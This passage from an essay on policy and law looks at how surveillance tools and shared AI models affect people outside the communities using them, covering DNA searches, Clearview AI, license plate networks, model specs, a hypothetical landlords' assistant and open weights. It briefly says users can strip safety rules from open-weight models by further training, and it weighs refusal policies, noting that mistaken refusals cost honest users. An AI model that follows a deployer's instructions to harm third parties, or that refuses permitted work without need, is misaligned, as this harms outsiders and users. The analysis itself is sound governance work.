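3. Knowing their sex halves the list, to about 16.

Knowing the person's exact year of birth would leave only one or two candidates. Erlich and colleagues estimated that a database covering just 2% of a population could provide a third-cousin match for nearly everyone in that population. Forty-nine of every 50 people police could trace through such a database would never have given a sample. The estimate was for people of European descent, who made up most of the database the team studied, and the figures would differ for other groups.

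GEDmatch changed its rules in 2019 so that police could search only the profiles of users who opted in. This respects the users' wishes but does little for their relatives, because one person who opts in can expose hundreds of relatives who would have refused. Maryland took a better approach in 2021 by limiting such searches to serious crimes and requiring a judge's approval. These limits protect relatives even if they have never heard of the website.

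### How one person's data lowers the price of another's

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) presents an economic model of this problem. A company buys personal data to predict things about people, and each person demands a price that covers the privacy lost by selling. But if someone similar has already sold, the company knows much of what it wanted to know about the second person, who has less privacy left to protect and so will accept a lower price.

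Take two sisters, Ana and Bea, whose data a company wants. Full knowledge of either sister is worth $100 to the company. Ana would need $50 to make up for being fully known, and Bea, who has more to hide, would need $200. Each sister's data also reveals 80% of what the company wants to know about the other. (In the model this share is the square of the correlation between them, so the correlation here is about 0.89. The model also adds some noise to the data, which this example leaves out.)

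If the sisters, Ana and Bea, had nothing in common, the company would buy Ana's data for $50 and leave Bea alone. Because they are alike, once one sister has sold her data, the other loses only the last 20% of her privacy by selling too. That 20% is worth $10 to Ana and $40 to Bea, so the company can buy both sets of data for $50.

| | Nothing in common | 80% in common |
|---|---|---|
| Price of Ana's data | $50 | $10 |
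| Price of Bea's data | No sale | $40 |
| Company's gain | $50 | $150 |
| Ana's gain or loss | $0 | −$40 |
| Bea's gain or loss | $0 | −$160 |
| Total | $50 | −$50 |

Both sisters agreed to sell, yet everyone together is $50 worse off than if neither had sold. The low prices depend on each sister expecting the other to sell. If Ana insisted on her full $50, the company would buy only her data, because the remaining 20% about Bea is worth only $20 to it. Bea would lose $160 and receive nothing. A low price for data is therefore poor evidence that people don't value their privacy.

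Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could remove from each seller's data whatever it reveals about people who haven't sold theirs. That might work for shopping habits, but it would make DNA data useless to detectives who rely on the links between relatives.

The same reasoning applies to towns that share license plate records. If nine of the ten towns on a commuter's route already share theirs, the tenth protects the commuter very little by refusing, and it would lose access to the other towns' cameras. It may well join even if all ten towns would have preferred that nobody did, so its decision to join is weak evidence that its residents approve of the network.

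### Clearview AI and the reach of national law

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs of people from public websites. Police upload a picture of a face, and the software finds other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. If an American city votes to let its police use the tool, officers will also search the faces of people in Leeds and Lagos. Collecting the pictures was the decision that exposed those people, and Clearview needed nobody's permission to do it, so rules about sharing came too late to protect them.

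Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK. Clearview appealed, arguing that the Commissioner had no power over the case because its customers were police and security agencies outside Britain. In October 2023 a tribunal agreed. It accepted that the service involved monitoring people in Britain, but held that British data law doesn't cover the acts of foreign governments or Clearview's work for them.

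The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that a private company doesn't gain a foreign state's protection by selling to that state, and sent the case back to the lower tribunal. This is the better rule because otherwise any company could escape the laws that protect outsiders by selling to foreign governments, and foreign police could buy information they would have no right to collect in Britain themselves.

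Legal authority over a company doesn't guarantee that it will comply. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the French authority added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not shown that it had complied. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the European Union and that the decision was unenforceable. Ofcom has had the same trouble with 4chan. In Clearview's case, a country can't solve the problem by blocking a website, because the users are abroad.

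Clearview has been easier to restrain where it does business. To settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric data, it agreed in 2022 to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide and, for five years, to Illinois police. Illinois's strict law thereby protected people in other states too.

Courts in Canada have upheld provincial regulators' orders against Clearview, but in 2025 an Alberta court struck down part of the province's consent rule for public information. It found that the rule violated free expression because it was so broad that it could cover ordinary search engines. A law against building face-identification tools can be narrower than a law against copying public web pages.

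### Crimes solved for other people

Surveillance can also help outsiders, and these benefits should count on the same terms as the harms. The Golden State Killer's victims lived all over California. Flock says its cameras have helped find homicide suspects, hit-and-run drivers and kidnap victims, and many of those cases must have crossed town lines. A town that refuses to share its data may protect a visitor's privacy but also make it harder to find the person who robbed someone in the next town.

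Anyone who claims such a benefit should have to show what would have happened under a narrower rule. Police can usually get a warrant to trace a murder suspect's car, so requiring one would lose only the cases where the delay ruins the search or the evidence is too weak to persuade a judge. The Oklahoma search led to a large quantity of methamphetamine, which was a real benefit to some people. But if deputies may search any car with an out-of-state plate, they will also examine the travels of many innocent people, whom nobody counts because they never appear in court.

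Even if crime falls near the cameras, some of it may have moved elsewhere, as happened with Mexico's advertised car trackers. From December 2027, police in Washington state will have to publish the number of stolen cars recovered, the stops and arrests that followed a match, and the total number of plates read. It would also help to know how old each useful record was. Suppose that plate records helped to solve 100 crimes in a year, and that in 90 of them the police relied on a record less than three days old. Keeping every driver's records for another 18 days would then have helped to solve at most ten more crimes, and fewer if the police could have solved some of those with a warrant or another witness.

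### Local votes, limits on sharing and national floors

Since 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union and local groups have persuaded about two dozen cities and counties, including Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco, to pass surveillance ordinances. These ordinances generally require police to publish a report on any new surveillance technology, hold a public hearing and get the council's approval before they buy it. Many also require yearly reports.

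These laws make it much less likely that a police force will join a national network without anyone noticing. They also produce records that outsiders can use. But they give a vote only to residents, though the cameras also record visitors, so they fall well short of the all-affected principle. With little extra work, a council could improve its report by stating what share of the recorded cars come from elsewhere and which outside police forces could search the data.

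Limits on sharing deal more directly with the worst harms. If a town's records stay within the state, a visitor is subject to the laws of the place they chose to visit, but not also to those of Texas. The town can still use its cameras to find stolen cars. By the six questions, this is the lightest remedy that addresses most of the harm. Outsiders can't avoid the cameras, since the law requires them to display a plate, and a deportation that began with a search is hard to reverse.

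State limits still leave gaps. Washington's police need a warrant to obtain license-plate data from private owners, but the state can't impose that rule on police elsewhere. Retailers such as Home Depot and Lowe's share records from their Flock cameras with law enforcement. A national minimum standard could require a warrant for any search of old records, limit how long they are kept and cover private cameras.

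The national government is one of the searchers, so its own agencies gain from weak rules. In most of the other cases, the concern is that a higher authority might be slow, ignorant or too close to an industry. Congress could set minimum national protections that let ICE search every camera in the country, and then forbid states to be stricter. National protections would be worth having only if states and towns could exceed them and independent judges, rather than the agencies that want the records, decided when a search was justified.

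## General-purpose models adapted by many deployers

Flock stopped outside police from searching cameras in three states by changing software that all its customers rent. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models have the same kind of power over a much wider range of decisions. A bank, a hospital and a congregation can each adapt one model to its own purposes, and the developer's rules apply to all three. When a deployer's instructions harm someone who never uses the system, the developer, a company that nobody elected, is often the only higher authority that can act straight away.

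### Aligned with the operator or with everyone affected

An AI system has *direct alignment* if it pursues the goals of whoever operates it. It has *social alignment* if its goals fit those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) illustrates the distinction with Mark, who builds a recommendation system for a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he gave the system was too narrow. If he knows about the polarisation and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed. Better engineering would fix only the first failure, even though the software and the harm are the same in both cases.

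Most tools for customising a model improve direct alignment. A clearer system prompt, for example, makes an assistant follow a community's wishes more closely, but this helps outsiders only if the community wants to avoid harming them. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (*Full-Stack Alignment*, 2025) expect the gap between following a community's wishes and protecting outsiders to persist as AI improves. They give the example of a trading bot that obeys the letter of financial rules while violating their spirit.

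Korinek and Balwit's definition of social alignment allows some harm to outsiders. A company's AI may take customers from a rival, for example, as long as it competes lawfully, because society accepts competition. Korinek and Balwit also acknowledge that no voting method can produce a complete and consistent ranking of what society wants, so they settle for a partial ranking made up of the choices on which nearly everyone agrees. Larger groups agree on fewer choices, and humanity as a whole agrees on little more than matters such as avoiding its own extinction. A developer that serves the whole world therefore has good reason to set few fixed rules.

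### Agency law and harm to third parties

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) draws on the law of agency, which requires people who act for others, such as brokers and employees, to be loyal to them. Kolt warns that loyalty alone is a poor goal for AI. A perfectly loyal system told to run an online shop might charge some customers unfairly high prices or buy products that do severe environmental damage.

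The law limits what human agents do to third parties partly by making the principal pay. The principal is liable for wrongs the agent commits while acting within its authority, for wrongs the principal approves afterwards, and for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent. Kolt offers these rules as models for new law, without arguing that courts should apply agency law directly to AI systems.

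The rule on carelessness fits deployers well. A town that never checks its assistant's warnings about roofers has supervised it badly, even if nobody told the assistant to make false accusations. But two features of agency law could let deployers escape liability too easily. First, a principal is less likely to be liable for an agent it doesn't control, so a deployer could reduce its liability by leaving its system unsupervised. Second, liability for carelessness covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems that behave so unpredictably. One solution is to ask whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable. A town can predict that its assistant will sometimes accuse the wrong roofer, even if it can't predict which one.

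Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to remedy it. This would often make the developer liable, because it has the safety tests and can change the model. The developer shouldn't always be liable, though, because a deployer knows its own instructions and members much better. A sensible division would hold the deployer responsible for harm caused by its instructions, and the developer for faults that appear regardless of the instructions.

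### What deployers and users may change

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both. ("Developer" is OpenAI's word for what this reference calls a deployer.)

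The version of the Model Spec OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier sets out the levels of authority in detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the new one similar in philosophy and practice, so the older levels are still a fair guide.

| Level | Who writes it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | Nobody, in any conversation |
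| System | OpenAI | Only OpenAI, for example to suit a user's age |
| Developer | The deployer, with some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI's rules above it; the deployer can change the defaults |
| User | The user, with some defaults from OpenAI | The levels above it; the user or deployer can change the defaults |
| Guideline | OpenAI | The deployer or user, even by implication |

OpenAI sorts the rules for its models into levels. Users can override a guideline implicitly, as when someone asks for a realistic pirate and so sets aside the guideline against swearing. The root rules, at the top, mostly forbid behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe, physically hurt someone, break the law or undermine the levels themselves. Below them, OpenAI gives deployers a lot of freedom, partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business. That risk protects users, but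 it doesn't protect people who aren't the deployer's customers.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its constitution for Claude, which Fortune (2026) reported on in January, contains a few "hard constraints", such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Anthropic accepts that such rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but thinks they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Deployers, which Anthropic calls operators, can restrict Claude's default behaviour, change it or let users change it, within Anthropic's guidelines, but they can't turn Claude against users. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere.

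Both companies want their models to consider third parties. OpenAI treats the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions as part of harm minimisation, and the circumstances of the people affected as part of care. Anthropic wants Claude to work for operators and users while giving weight to other people's interests. Relevant factors include how likely and severe a harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and whether they consented. These are close to the six questions proposed earlier, but an outsider isn't in the conversation to raise them, so the model can consider only what it can infer about that person.

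Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed a different arrangement in 2024, often called personalisation within bounds. National and international law would set restrictions that nobody could remove, the model's provider could add more, and users could tailor everything else. The companies' schemes also allow tailoring, but the company writes the outermost rules and decides how to turn the law into instructions. Kirk and colleagues give legislatures that role, which answers part of the complaint that developers are unelected. Their proposal is mainly about individuals, though, and a deployer with thousands of members can do far more damage to outsiders than one person with unusual preferences.

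### A landlords' assistant

Suppose an association of 3,000 landlords offers its members an assistant built on a rented model. The association tells the model to search for information about each person who applies for a flat, report any illnesses or children, present everything it finds as fact, and give a lower ranking to anyone who has ever complained to a housing inspector. Members like this because it saves them trouble. The applicants don't use the assistant and don't know it exists.

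The instruction meets the layers in this order:

1. *Fixed rules.* US law generally forbids landlords to reject people because they are disabled or have children. The developer's rules against illegal conduct should therefore block that part of the instruction.
2. *Honesty.* Both companies want their models to be truthful about what they don't know, so the model should label a rumour as a rumour. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI lists damaging falsehoods about a person among the errors that expressing uncertainty can reduce.
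3. *The deployer's instruction.* Suppose local law allows landlords to hold past complaints against an applicant. The association also has an ordinary business reason, since disputes cost money. No fixed rule clearly forbids the ranking.
4. *Harm to third parties.* The model has to weigh the association's wishes against the applicant's interests. One model might produce the ranking, while another might list the complaints and decline to rank anyone.
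5. *The user's request.* A landlord can ask for a shorter report but can't unlock anything that the higher levels forbid.

The layers remove the worst of the instruction but leave the ranking to chance. The six questions give a firmer answer. Losing a flat because you once reported a broken boiler is a real harm, and nearly all of it falls on people outside the association. If the association's members own most of the flats in town, applicants can't avoid that harm either.

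The developer can see the instruction but can't tell whether a tenant's complaint was justified. A housing regulator could find out, though more slowly. The lightest adequate remedy is a minimum standard with two parts: applicants can see and correct their reports, and landlords can't penalize them for honest complaints to an inspector. The developer could require the first part of every deployer next week. The second is housing policy, so a legislature should decide it. The association would still control its leases, its tone and the references it asks for.

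### Small harms across many deployers

A landlord who judges applicants independently can wrongly deny someone one flat, but a model shared by many landlords can repeat that mistake at all of them. Suppose ten landlords each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. If all ten rely on one model that always makes the same mistake about the same person, the chance is 10%, and the rejected applicants can't rent from any of the ten, even though no landlord has become less accurate.

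Real cases lie between these extremes because deployers give the model different instructions and data. This local variation helps outsiders by giving a rejected applicant a better chance elsewhere. A shared model also has an advantage. Korinek and Balwit note that bias in lending is easier to establish with an algorithm than it was when individual loan officers made the decisions.

Other harms are too rare for any single deployer to notice. Suppose a kind of request is worth $1 to each honest user, but one person in a million uses it to do $5 million of damage. Over a million requests, the benefit is about $1 million and the expected harm is $5 million, so the model should refuse. A deployer that receives 500 such requests has only about one chance in 2,000 of seeing a dangerous one. Its clean record is almost no evidence that the requests are safe, but it will probably regard the refusal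 as pointless.

To deal with this, Anthropic asks Claude to treat its answers as policies, considering everyone who might plausibly send the same message. This is a strong argument for having the developer set some limits, since it can see the whole pattern. But a mistaken refusal spreads in the same way. If the damage in this example were $500,000, a refusal would cost honest users twice what it saved everyone else.

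### Agents that act on outsiders

A chatbot's advice usually affects outsiders only if a community member acts on it, and the member may decide not to. An AI agent can send an email, place a bid or file a complaint itself.

Suppose a resident who needs a new roof would once have asked three roofers for quotes, but the resident's agent asks 40 because asking takes almost no effort. If each quote takes half an hour, the roofers spend 20 hours on one job instead of an hour and a half, and 39 of them get nothing for it. The resident may save a little money. Roofers could respond by charging for quotes, and Korinek and Balwit point out that letting injured parties charge a fee is equivalent to taxing the harm and giving them the revenue. A fee works for roofers because they can refuse to reply until someone pays, but it doesn't help a person whom an agent has named in a false complaint to the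 police.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added two principles for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025. An agent should stay within a scope of actions and costs agreed with the user. It should also prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. The second principle limits some harm to outsiders, but the agent and its user still set the scope without the roofers. The 2026 update adds a default that models should follow relevant social norms, which might discourage the 40 requests if the model recognises them as rude.

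Kolt discusses proposals for identifiers that reveal when an AI agent is involved, logs of agents' actions, and real-time tracking. With an identifier and a log, the falsely accused person would know whom to complain about and have evidence for the complaint. Tracking every agent all the time would go too far, because whoever did the tracking would learn a lot about the people the agents deal with, as the operators of a license plate reader network do about drivers.

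AI agents can also hire other agents, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Agency law normally requires the principal's consent before an agent appoints a subagent. A similar rule for AI would help if it also made the original deployer responsible for every agent in the chain. Kolt also describes a case where one company runs both the buyer's agent and the seller's. The developer is then the higher authority over both sides of the bargain, and it may have commercial reasons to favour one.

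### Publishing the weights

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights the developer publishes, so anyone can download, run and modify it. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, while continuing to sell access to other models.

Nearly every limit described so far depends on the developer running the model. When OpenAI runs a model for deployers, it can tighten a rule overnight, watch for misuse and close a deployer's account. It can do none of this with a copy that runs on someone else's computer. The root rules hold in that copy only as far as training has built them in, and a user can remove them with further training. Later decisions about what deployers may do therefore depend on whether the developer releases copies of the model.

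That decision may harm outsiders. Kolt lists automated cyberattacks among the ways malicious people could misuse AI agents. With a cheap open model, they could run many attacks, and no company could close their accounts. If an attack takes a few cents of computing instead of an afternoon of a criminal's time, a small charity that was not worth attacking before may become a target. Even if good security practice would stop such attacks, the charity has to pay for it, though it had no say in the model's release.

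Some such attacks could happen without open models, because criminals could rent a model under a false name or through a reseller. But a company can cut off that access when it discovers it, which it can't do once it has published the model.

The best argument for open weights, however, is that they give a community real authority over its AI system. A deployer that rents a model has authority only as long as the developer allows it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although it left the version for deployers unchanged at the time. When the US government's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, everyone who had built on that model lost it, whatever they used it for. A congregation with its own copy of a model can keep the same version for ten years, run it without sending members' questions to a company, and retrain it when the developer's values don't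 suit the congregation. Open weights also protect dissidents, whose government might pressure a developer to refuse them.

Both arguments are sound, and which should prevail depends on the model. A small model that summarises council minutes in Welsh gives criminals almost nothing new, but one that finds unknown flaws in hospital software better than anything else available gives them a lot. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so before a developer releases a powerful model, outside testers should compare it with what attackers already have. The developer could also rent the model out first and release the weights once defenders have had time to fix the flaws it finds. Communities would get the most capable models late, but would then own them outright. The delay protects outsiders only if other developers wait too, since one equally capable open model is enough for an attacker.

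### The developer's values as a spillover

The limits developers set also have spillovers. Laukkonen and colleagues write that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. These people have no vote on the rules. If Leibo and colleagues are right that no principle is neutral, a fixed rule carries one company's moral tradition into every deployer's domain. Good intentions don't remove the problem. Korinek and Balwit point out that if an altruist tries to give an AI system society's goals but is wrong about what society wants, "the supposed altruist would become a dictator".

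In October 2025, for example, OpenAI added a root-level section to the Model Spec on respecting "real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The rule may well be good for lonely users, but a service for housebound adults can't switch it off, even if its members want a closer companion. Since the harm falls mainly on the members, spillovers can't justify the rule. It needs a different defence, such as protecting people who can't easily look after their own interests. That defence works well for teenagers, for whom OpenAI has separate principles, but less well for adults who understand what they are choosing.

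Communities have even less reason to be bound by limits that protect the company. One stated aim of the 2025 Spec was to shield OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. The legal scholar Yuval Shany observes, in an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that Anthropic's constitution generally puts the company's interests ahead of those of users and operators. A company may refuse business that would embarrass it, but it shouldn't present the refusal as protecting outsiders.

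Defenders of developers' limits can point out that the most important rules are public. OpenAI has put the Model Spec in the public domain and made some changes to it in response to public comments. Lawfare contrasts Claude's constitution, which seems to invite public review, with the system prompts that other AI companies keep private. Shany also considers the constitution a real contribution to transparency, but thinks it could have gone further.

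Publication lets deployers see the limits before building on a model, and lets critics quote them. It doesn't guarantee that the model follows them, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. A company can also rewrite the rules. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, suggests that Anthropic should at least promise to consult the philosopher Amanda Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to say so publicly if it overrides either. That would slow down a careless amendment, but people outside the company would still have no part in the decision, since Askell works for Anthropic and Claude is its product.

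Outside audits can test whether a model behaves as its developer promises. Kolt supports giving auditors more information about leading models, including their code and training data. To detect spillovers, auditors should also examine what deployed systems do to people who don't use them. For instance, they could give a model the landlords' instruction and count how many invented applicants it ranks lower because of a complaint. But an audit can't establish whether the rule itself is good, because a model might perfectly enforce a narrow-minded one.

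The best answer to the complaint that developers are unelected is for legislatures to write the minimum protections for outsiders. Korinek and Balwit describe two ways to do this. A law can bind the people who operate an AI system and leave them to control it, or it can impose a standard on the system itself. The second is useful when a deployer doesn't care about the law. For example, the landlords' assistant would refuse to produce an illegal ranking even if the association wanted one. The developer would then be enforcing a rule that voters can change. Legislators in one country still can't represent people in another, and a national minimum could do damage if it came with a ban on stricter state laws.

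Developers would still have to make many decisions that no legislature has considered. For each fixed rule, a developer could publish whom it protects and from what. If the rule protects outsiders, a deployer that wants an exception should have to show that those outsiders would be safe without the rule. If the rule protects only the deployer's own adult members, the developer should normally turn it into a default. An independent panel that includes people who don't use the model could hear appeals. It would be slow and could take only a few cases a year, but one decision about a shared model would settle the matter for thousands of deployers.
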